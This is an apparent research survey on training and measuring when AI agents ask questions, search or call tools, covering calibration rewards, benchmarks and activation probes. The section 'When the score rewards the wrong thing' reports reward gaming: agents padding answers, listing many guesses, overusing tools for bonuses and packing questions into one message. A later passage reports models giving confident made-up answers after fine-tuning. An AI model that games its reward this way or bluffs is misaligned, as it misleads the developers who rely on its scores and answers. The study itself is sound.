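Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the agent's confidence informative during training. Their agent chooses between answering, calling a tool, asking the user and saying that it can't help. They measure its uncertainty by *perplexity*, which is 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 100% and 2 if it gave every token 50%. The reward is:

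reward = format score + answer score + *c* × decision score

*c* = σ(*m* / 0.1)

Here *m* is the average perplexity of wrong decisions minus that of right ones, and σ, as in the formula for probes, gives a value between 0 and 1. If wrong decisions average 1.3 and right ones 1.2, *c* is 0.73. If the averages are swapped, *c* is 0.27. So the agent gets a larger reward for a right decision on questions where it is more confident in right decisions than in wrong ones.

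They tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model. The last column measures how much the perplexities of right and wrong decisions overlap, so a lower figure means perplexity better separates right decisions from wrong ones.

| Training | Right decisions | Unsupported tool calls | Wrongly answered directly | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.4% | 41.5% | 17.1% | 34.5% |
| Ordinary reward | 72.5% | 5.7% | 24.8% | 70.2% |
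| Uncertainty-aligned reward | 80.8% | 17.8% | 5.1% | 35.3% |

The ordinary reward removed most of the needless tool calls, but it made the model answer directly more often when it shouldn't have and made the model's confidence much less useful. The new reward kept the confidence about as informative as before and nearly eliminated the wrong direct answers, though it left more unsupported calls.

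It is less clear why the method works. Every attempt at a question gets the same *c*, so a wrong attempt gets no extra reward if the agent was unsure. The benchmark also sets the right decisions, which are the same for every model, so the training improves the agent's judgement of requests more than its knowledge of its own gaps.

A more direct approach is to have the agent state its confidence and subtract the Brier penalty:

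reward = *y* − (*s* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s* is the stated confidence. If the agent's real chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is highest when *s* = *p*. At *p* = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. With honest confidence, the expected reward works out at *p*², so the agent still does best by giving its most probable answer. This reward improves the estimate that the agent needs for deciding whether to search, but doesn't by itself teach it to search.

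### Separating the estimate from the choice

These methods train one model both to judge its chances of success and to act on that judgment. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) instead uses a separate estimator to put probabilities in the prompt, and the agent reasons about how to use them.

They first tested whether a small model could do this reasoning, using a game like Weitzman's boxes. One of three boxes holds a prize. The agent can check boxes before choosing one, but each check multiplies the prize's value by a factor *γ* below 1. It should stop checking and choose a box once that box's chance of holding the prize is above *γ*. An 8-billion-parameter model followed the best policy in 23% of games when it wasn't told each box's probability of holding the prize, and in 94% when it was. When it was told the probabilities but couldn't write out its reasoning, it did so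 in only 20%.

Next came trivia questions with an optional search. The estimator was the model's stated confidence, recalibrated on other questions, which cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3. A search multiplied the reward for a right answer by *γ*, so the agent should search if:

*γ* × (chance of being right with a search) ≥ (chance of being right without)

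With a search, the model answered correctly about 58% of the time. At *γ* = 0.5, it should therefore search when its chance of answering correctly without one is below 29%.

| Policy | Searches | Right answers | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Agent decides without estimates | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Agent decides with estimates | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

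Most of the gain over the fixed policies came from letting the agent reason about the choice at all. The estimates added only 0.01, though they made the agent respond more to the price.

In the third task, the agent had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code and see whether it worked. A small estimator guessed the format from the file's name. Ding and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train agents on this task, with and without the estimator's guesses. The agent trained without them always ran a test before its first piece of code, regardless of the relative penalties for testing and running code. The agent trained with them adapted to the penalties and scored 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the other agent.

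The practical advantage may be larger than these differences suggest. When a developer updates the agent, she can refit the estimator on new test questions instead of rewriting the demonstrations. If the manager becomes busier, the developer can edit the prompt to raise the penalty for asking questions.

### Does reward favour calibration?

In a 2021 essay, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, Leo Gao predicted that training on reward, unlike imitation, would favour calibration. Imitation penalises an agent for being less sure than a demonstrator who knew more. Training on reward scores the agent on its own results, so the agent should learn to act on its own uncertainty.

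The evidence supports this only for some kinds of reward. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, rewarding a model for right decisions made its confidence less useful for telling right decisions from wrong ones. Gao's prediction wasn't quite about this loss of discrimination, but an agent needs discrimination to know when to ask. Ding and colleagues' agent got a higher reward after reinforcement learning (0.259, up from 0.229), but it still tested first at every penalty level. They suggest that an agent trained on trivia for a long time is more likely to memorise facts than to recalibrate its confidence.

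If the reward depends only on the final answer, an agent has no reason to report its doubts accurately. It gains from knowing its limits only when it can act on them, for example by accepting a penalty to search or partial credit for declining to answer. The results of Gul and colleagues fit Gao's prediction under those conditions, as does the earlier experiment in which a reward for justified confidence left a model with low confidence in most of its wrong answers. Even then, the agent has to try both options often enough to learn when each is better.

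### When the score rewards the wrong thing

An agent may learn to raise its score without doing what the developer wanted. *MaskSearch* (2025) rewarded a search agent for including the words of the right answer, and the agent padded its answers with irrelevant information. When the researchers penalised long answers, it listed several possible answers within the length limit.

Bonuses for using tools have similar effects. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a bonus for right answers that used a tool raised the share of attempts with a tool call from about 20% to 100% but brought only marginal gains. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found that a bonus of 0.1 increased tool calls both on questions the model failed without tools and on those it could already answer.

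Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, avoided such bonuses for this reason. Instead, they trained on very hard maths problems, where the model has more to gain from running code. This worked only from a good starting point. When they started from an early stage of fine-tuning, when the model called tools often but badly, reinforcement learning strengthened the bad habits until training collapsed.

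An agent can also game a penalty on each question. If it is penalized per message, it could put six questions into one message, or ask the manager to "describe your requirements". Penalizing the effort of answering, as *Ask Less, Ask Better* does, would remove most of the benefit of these tactics.

**Raters who dislike questions** can teach an agent to guess. Suppose that in preference training, one reply is a table of quotes sorted by price and the other asks how to sort the quotes. In the earlier example, asking was worth 0.9 to the manager and an uncorrected guess 0.68. But a rater who sees only these replies compares a finished table with no table. If 60% of raters wanted the quotes sorted by price, most raters will prefer the guess. This may partly explain why, in Omar Shaikh and colleagues' study, preference training made models less likely to check what people meant. Raters could instead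 judge the whole conversation, including the table that follows the question.

**Simulated users** can have the opposite effect. Reinforcement learning takes far more conversations than a developer could ask real people to have, so another model usually plays the user. It replies at once, never shows impatience and has a precisely defined goal, so an agent trained with it will overestimate how useful its questions are. In the threshold example, where a mistake lost 1 point and help deducted 0.2, the agent should ask below 90% confidence if the answer is always right, but only below 70% if the answer is right 80% of the time. If real managers are right 80% of the time, an agent trained with a perfect user would ask them unnecessary questions when its confidence is between 70% and 90%.

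A simulated user may also volunteer too much. If it replies to "Anything else I should know?" with the exact delivery limit, the agent has no reason to learn to ask for the limit. A real manager would probably say no, because she doesn't know the agent is missing it. Developers can make the simulated user answer only what the agent asks, and sometimes reply late, wrongly or not at all. They would still need records of real conversations to know how often to include late, wrong or missing replies.

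## Measuring whether an agent seeks at the right times

A developer who has trained an agent to seek information can't tell whether the training worked by counting the agent's questions and searches. Suppose two agents face the same 100 questions, and each would get the same 40 wrong without help. If one searches on those 40 and the other searches on 40 it would have gotten right anyway, both have searched 40 times, but only the first searched when it needed help.

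| | Seeks on the 40 it would get wrong | Seeks on the 60 it would get right | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Agent B | 16 | 24 | 40 |

Suppose agents A and B each face 100 questions, would get 40 wrong without help, and seek help on 40. A seeks help on 90% of the questions it would get wrong and 7% of the rest. B seeks help on 40% of each group, so its seeking is unrelated to whether it needs help. If help always gives the right answer, A gets 96 questions right and B gets 76.

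The earlier scoring gave 1 point for a right answer, subtracted 1 for a wrong one and deducted 0.2 for seeking help. Under this scoring, A averages 0.84 points and B averages 0.44. An agent that always sought help would average 0.80, and one that never did would average 0.20. B in effect seeks help on a random 40% of the questions, so it can't beat the better of those two policies, whatever the deduction for help.

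Most available figures only partly measure whether an agent seeks information at the right times. Anthropic's study of Claude Code counted how often the agent asked, but not how often it would have failed without asking. Tokens per correctness measures how many tokens an agent uses for each correct answer, but doesn't show which searches contributed to it.

### A loss for each task

A fuller measurement takes six steps:

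1. Run the agent on each task several times without help to estimate its unaided success rate, *p*.
2. Run the same agent as many times again, but make it seek. The share it gets right is its aided success rate, *r*.
3. Calculate what seeking gains, net of its cost: gain = (*r* − *p*)(1 + *L*) − *c*, where a wrong answer loses *L* points and seeking deducts *c*. The agent should seek if the gain is above zero.
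4. Let the agent choose freely, and count how often it fails to seek when it should (missed seeking) and seeks when it shouldn't (needless seeking).
5. Plot its seeking rate against *p*.
6. For each task, multiply the size of the gain by how often the agent made the wrong choice. The average is the agent's loss compared with an ideal seeker.

Here are four kinds of task for the purchasing agent, with *L* = 1 and *c* = 0.2.

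| Task | Unaided success | Aided success | Gain | Agent seeks | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Material of a common seal | 100% | 100% | −0.2 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Size from a worn label | 80% | 100% | +0.2 | 30% | 0.14 |
| Plant's delivery limit | 50% | 95% | +0.7 | 40% | 0.42 |
| Price of a part nobody makes any more | 10% | 10% | −0.2 | 90% | 0.18 |

If the four kinds are equally common, this agent averages 0.23 points per task, which is 0.195 below the ideal seeker and also below the 0.325 that an agent would average by always seeking. It seeks most where seeking can't help, and it misses 60% of the delivery limits. Those misses account for more than half of its loss. Neither its overall seeking rate nor the plot in step 5 reveals these errors. The agent seeks on 45% of tasks, close to the ideal 50%, and its seeking rate falls steadily from 90% where it is usually wrong to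 20% where it is always right. (For agent B, the line would be flat.) A second plot, with the gain on the horizontal axis, would show the problem.

Unlike the ideal seeker, no real agent knows *p* and *r* for every task, so some loss is unavoidable. The figure is therefore most useful for comparing agents or versions of the same agent.

People may also disagree about *c*. In the first example, seeking must deduct more than about 0.13 points for agent A to beat an agent that always seeks. A developer who sets *c* at 0.1 for the manager's time would conclude that A should ask every time, while one who sets it at 0.2 would prefer A as it is. It's therefore better to report the loss for several values of *c* than to pick one and hide the choice inside a single score.

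Published measures often cover only one kind of mistake. For example, *SAAS* (2026) reports how often search agents search on questions they could have answered from memory. Agents trained with a reward for right answers searched on every such question, and the training method in *SAAS* lowered the average to 60.6%. The paper also counts redundant searches after the first one. Neither measure penalises an agent that never searches, and nor does Qian and colleagues' overuse rate.

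### Labels for each model

Many benchmarks label each task once, for all models. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) built 1,076 tasks and sorted them into those that need tools, such as looking up live data, and those that don't, such as translating a paragraph. Their results show why accuracy isn't enough, since Qwen3-max completed 96% of the tasks that needed no tools but scored only 15.5 out of 100 on a combined measure of naming the tools a task needs and using only those. However, a weak model would also lose points for using a tool it needs if the benchmark labels the task as needing none.

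Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, instead labelled questions separately for each of four small models. They used 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions from TruthfulQA. Each model answered every question ten times without tools, and they labelled a question as needing a tool if the model got it wrong even once. Then they gave the model a calculator or a search engine and recorded whether the model used it.

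Some models needed tools much more often than others. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator on 14% of the arithmetic problems, and Llama 3.2 3B on 52%. The next table, calculated from their counts, shows how often each model used a tool when it needed one and when it didn't.

| Model | Calculator, needed | Calculator, not needed | Search, needed | Search, not needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
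| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

None of the models came close to agent A. Most used tools somewhat more often when they needed them, but Llama 3.2 3B used the calculator more on problems it could reliably solve alone.

Cheng and colleagues' main figure is the share of questions on which need and behaviour didn't match, which was 26.5% to 54.0% for arithmetic and 30.8% to 41.8% for factual questions. This figure can be misleading on its own, because in seven of the eight combinations of model and subject, never using a tool would have lowered it. Qwen3-8B's mismatch on arithmetic would have dropped from 41.7% to 14.5%, even though the model would have skipped the calculator on every problem where it needed one. Counting mismatches gives an unnecessary calculator call the same weight as a wrong answer, which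 is why the sixth step above weights each mistake by its gain.

The labels also depend on luck. A model that gets a problem right 95% of the time has about a 23% chance of failing at least once in five runs, 40% in ten and 54% in fifteen. So the more runs Cheng and colleagues did, the more questions counted as needing a tool. On average, 22.5% of the factual questions did with five runs, 28.2% with ten and 31.4% with fifteen.

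Using *p* itself, rather than whether the model ever failed, avoids this drift but not the noise. If a model's true success rate on a task is 50%, an estimate from ten runs will typically be off by about 16 points. This noise can considerably change the counts of missed and needless seeking. It affects the loss less, because the tasks easiest to mislabel are those near the threshold, where the gain is close to zero.

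Noise also makes the ideal seeker look better than it could be, as with the "best choice in hindsight" in Wu and colleagues' search experiment. A developer can reduce this inflation by setting the labels with half the runs and computing the loss with the other half. Xie and colleagues instead deal with noise by defining over-searching across a whole set of questions rather than one question at a time.

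A single run can miss unreliable answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, in groups of four that differed only in details such as names or layout. The top five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. But when they tried each question four times, they got all 16 answers in a group right for an average of only 85.8% of groups. The questions aren't typical, because earlier models had failed on them at least once.

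Cheng and colleagues also leave out the second step in their labels, because they don't check whether the tool improves the model's answers. By their definition, Llama 3.2 3B would need a calculator for most of the multiplications in Wu and colleagues' tests, even though having one only made its answers worse.

### The gap between knowing and doing

A model may fail to use a tool because its activations don't represent the need for one, or because they do but the model doesn't act on it. To distinguish these causes, Cheng and colleagues trained two probes on each model's activations. One predicted whether the model needed a tool, and the other whether it would use one.

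The first probe worked well on arithmetic but less well on factual questions, perhaps because a hard sum usually looks hard, while a question about an obscure fact can be short and plain. The second probe worked well in almost every case.

Each probe learns a direction in the model's activations. In the middle layers of some models, the two directions were partly aligned. But in the late layers at the end of the prompt, where the model determines its next token, they were almost at right angles. The same was true of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, where the cosine between them was −0.02 for arithmetic and 0.03 for factual questions.

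Cheng and colleagues then compared the model's actual need, the first probe's reading and the model's action for each question. In most of the mismatches between need and action, the probe's reading was right but the model didn't act in line with it, which they call a "knowing-doing gap". Many mismatches occurred where the probe gave near-certain readings, not just in borderline cases.

They also used the first probe to control the models. When it indicated a need, the program forced a tool call, and otherwise it blocked one. On new questions, the mismatch fell in all four tests:

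- from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions
- from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic, and from 28.7% to 15.9% on factual questions

This measures how well behaviour fits the labels, not how many final answers were right.

"Knowing" may be too strong a word for what the probe detects. A probe trained on arithmetic could learn to recognise long sums, which the model must represent to read the problem, even if the model has no estimate of its own chances of success. Pushing the model's activations along the second probe's direction did change whether it used a tool, so that direction plays a part in the decision. Cheng and colleagues had no comparable test for the first probe, and they describe its results as correlational. Either way, the activations contain information that would improve the model's choices, and the model makes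 little use of it.

Asking a model whether it needs a tool is a poor substitute for a probe. When Cheng and colleagues asked this before each task, Llama 3.1 8B said it needed no tool for any of the factual questions. Asking also changed the models' use of the calculator on 18% to 49% of arithmetic problems, compared with a plain request. A developer should therefore watch what the agent does without asking it first, or ask in a separate copy of the conversation, as Zhang and colleagues did in the experiment with a broken search tool.

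### Lucky guesses

If half of all plants can wait for their seals, an agent that guesses the delivery limit places the right order half the time. A benchmark that checks only the order scores those correct guesses the same as orders from an agent that asked.

Trinh and colleagues remove most of this luck by using gaps that an agent can't fill by guessing or searching. They kept a task only if models without a way to ask completed it at most 5% of the time. Each task has three to five such gaps, and the agent's score combines two rates:

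Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Recall* is the share of gaps the agent asks about, and *precision* is the share of its questions that address a gap. An agent that asks 50 questions and covers four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.7% of database tasks when it had all the information and 39.3% when it had to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped from 86.0% to 5.3%. About 55% of each model's questions addressed a gap in the information, but Claude's questions covered 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex's covered only 14%. Counting questions wouldn't show whether a model scored low because it asked too few questions or because it asked the wrong ones.

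A test of only an agent's first reply would miss most of these gaps. Claude's recall fell from 61% to 11% when it could read the request but not open the database.

If an agent could succeed by guessing, a developer could give it two versions of every task with identical instructions, one for a plant that can wait and one for a plant that can't, and give credit only when it gets both right. An agent that always orders from the same supplier without asking will get exactly one of each pair right, so it would earn no credit.

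### Facts that matter and facts that don't

In Trinh and colleagues' benchmark, every gap blocks the task, so a question about any gap is worth asking. In practice, an agent may lack many facts that wouldn't change what it should do. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that tests whether agents can distinguish these facts from the ones that would.

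One benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or nurses. The agent gets a request and records that are incomplete or out of date. An "operator", who is either a person or a simulated user, knows what has changed today. The agent can ask the operator questions, use an optimisation program and submit a plan. The plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible, 1 if it can't be carried out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best, capped at 1.

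For each hidden fact, the program computes a *regret*:

regret = min over plans *x* of max(loss of *x* if the fact doesn't hold, loss of *x* if it does)

Regret is how much worse the safest plan can turn out than the plan the agent would have chosen if it had known the fact. When the same plan is best either way, the regret is zero and the agent has no reason to ask.

In one task, two vehicles take passengers to their appointments. The records say that vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. An agent that knows only the records has a regret of 0.353 because of this change. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't affect the best plan. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a *twin*. An agent that asks about everything will learn both deadlines, while one that works out what could change its plan will ask mainly about vehicle 1.

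A fact can affect the result without affecting the decision. In a task about blending sweets, today's price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so knowing the price doesn't help the planner choose.

Regret takes the worse of two cases, whereas the value of information weights them by probability. Computing regret therefore doesn't require agreement on how likely a road closure is. But an unlikely closure counts as much as a likely one, so a fact with a regret above zero isn't always worth asking about.

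The table shows the results for four models. "Uncovered" means that the operator stated the fact before the agent submitted its first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts uncovered | Twins uncovered | Loss when it had to ask | Loss with all facts given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
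| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The models could mostly solve the problems when they had all the facts. When they had to ask, 58% to 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out. The three models that asked regularly uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins, so their questions only weakly favored facts that mattered. Even that difference is uncertain with 43 tasks. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% intervals overlap, at 42% to 63% for relevant facts and 30% to 53% for twins.

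The preference disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there, more than its average, but uncovered 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

Tang and colleagues judge an agent's asking by its first plan because a rejection gives the agent information. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans and it revised them up to twice. A benchmark that scored only the final result would credit the agent with finding information that it got from the rejections.

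### Who answers the questions

Simulated users can be too helpful in tests as well as in training. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. A person might write only "no, that won't work", while the simulated user would add that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00. An agent tested only with the simulated user therefore rarely has to ask a follow-up question.

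In the same 22 tasks with the same agent, 48.5% of first plans were unworkable with the simulated user, compared with 32.9% with people. For final plans, the rate was slightly lower with the simulated user, at 6.1% compared with 7.6%.

Tang and colleagues then built a second simulated user from the recorded sessions. It imitates how often people withhold facts, how much they write and how many facts they give at once. After a wrong plan, it left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies. It is probably a better stand-in for real users, though it imitates volunteers who read the facts from notes rather than managers who know their own plant. The volunteers were also told to answer only questions about a specific object, and they could see a check of each plan.

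### When one question affects many steps

In a long task, the value of a question depends on what else the agent finds out. In the vehicle example, the return time of vehicle 1 has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. For a rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes, the regret instead rises from 0 to 0.141. A developer who scored each question separately could therefore rate either one as important or nearly useless, depending on which other facts she assumed the agent knew.

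An evaluator can measure a question's effect directly by saving the task's state just before the agent asks it, then finishing the task several times with the question and several times without it. Liu and colleagues did this in their experiment with four options, but their labels often changed when they repeated the process. Everything that happens after the question adds noise, so longer tasks need more repetitions.

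In *AdaVDR*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) judge tool calls one at a time within long tasks that combine watching a video with searching the web. They remove a call from the training examples if the model they are training could have done without it, for instance because the model recognises a person without an image search. The same check could score an agent's logs, but it would find only needless calls and miss those the agent should have made, because it examines only calls that were made.

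Scoring whole tasks avoids having to divide credit among individual questions. Ask2Decide reports an "asking gap" of 0.56 to 0.81, which is the difference between an agent's loss when it has to ask for the facts and its loss when it is given all of them. The gap includes the combined effect of every question the agent failed to ask, but a developer can't tell from it which questions those were.

### Own gaps or copied habits

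An agent can do well on these measures by copying when someone else seeks information, if that person's knowledge gaps happen to resemble its own. It would then seek at the wrong times as soon as it learned more, or moved to work where its gaps differ from that person's. Ask2Decide and Trinh and colleagues' benchmark can't detect this problem, because they hide the same facts from every model. Two further tests could help detect it.

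The first compares the agent's own failures with what people find difficult, to see which better predicts when it seeks. This works only if the two differ, and they often do. In *The Shared Word* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch word puzzles that every human judgment had missed. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives an example of the reverse, a quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly ("lantern") but GPT-4o often got wrong ("torch").

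With enough questions, the developer can fit:

log-odds of seeking = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (agent's failure rate) + *b*₂ × (people's failure rate)

If the agent responds to gaps in its own knowledge, *b*₁ should be large and *b*₂ close to zero. If it has copied people's habits, it should be the other way round.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, ran a version of this test with models from 2024 and 2025. A model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen. Ackerman checked whether the model's earlier mistakes on the same questions predicted when it would delegate, after controlling for topic, question length and, for science questions, people's difficulty ratings. The mistakes predicted delegation for many models, but only weakly. The highest partial correlation was 0.3 (1 would be perfect).

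Outward signs of difficulty often predicted delegation at least as well, and some misled the models. For example, several models delegated more when a factual question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever did better with its teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone. It gained 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions.

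Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reached a more favourable result. GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. Its confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or topic did. In another model, Gemma 3 27B, editing the activations to raise or lower confidence moved the abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%. However, the difficulty scores came from repeated runs of GPT-4o, not from people. The study gives good evidence that models act on their confidence, but it doesn't test whether that confidence reflects gaps in the model's own knowledge or what people find hard.

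Part of the difference may come from noise. Ackerman mainly measured a model's gaps by whether it got a question right on a single attempt. A noisy predictor looks weaker than it is, and some of its effect is attributed to any related predictor that is measured more precisely. When Ackerman used the spread of the model's token probabilities instead, the highest correlation rose to nearly 0.5. Neither study looked at searches or questions to a user. Extending the test to these, with repeated runs of the agent and measured success rates for people, is still only a proposal.

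Such a test should also include another model's failures as a third predictor. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict which questions each would get right. Before seeing an answer, each model predicted the other's success about as well as its own. If another model's failures predict when an agent seeks as well as its own failures do, the agent may be responding to what is hard for language models in general.

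The second test changes what the agent knows. Suppose it asks about the delivery limit on 80% of orders at each of 200 plants, and the developer teaches it the limits of 100 of them. Different causes of asking would lead to different results:

| What guides the agent's asking | Asks about taught plants | Asks about other plants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own gaps | 10% | 80% |
| A copied habit | 80% | 80% |
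| A general lesson from the training to answer, not ask | 10% | 15% |

This test is also a proposal, and no known published study has run it on questions or searches. The closest study is *SEAT* (2025), which looked at whether models admit ignorance. It found that models that used to say they didn't know certain facts made up confident answers about them after ordinary fine-tuning on a different set of facts. This is the pattern in the last row.

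If the developer uses questions paired with answers to teach the limits, she also gives the agent 100 demonstrations of answering without asking. She could instead put the limits in ordinary documents, such as delivery notes, and train a second copy of the agent on the same number of documents about something else for comparison. She would also need to repeat the runs without help to confirm that the agent's success rate rose for the taught plants and stayed the same for the others. An agent can memorise a document and still be unable to use it when placing an order, in which case it would be right to keep asking.
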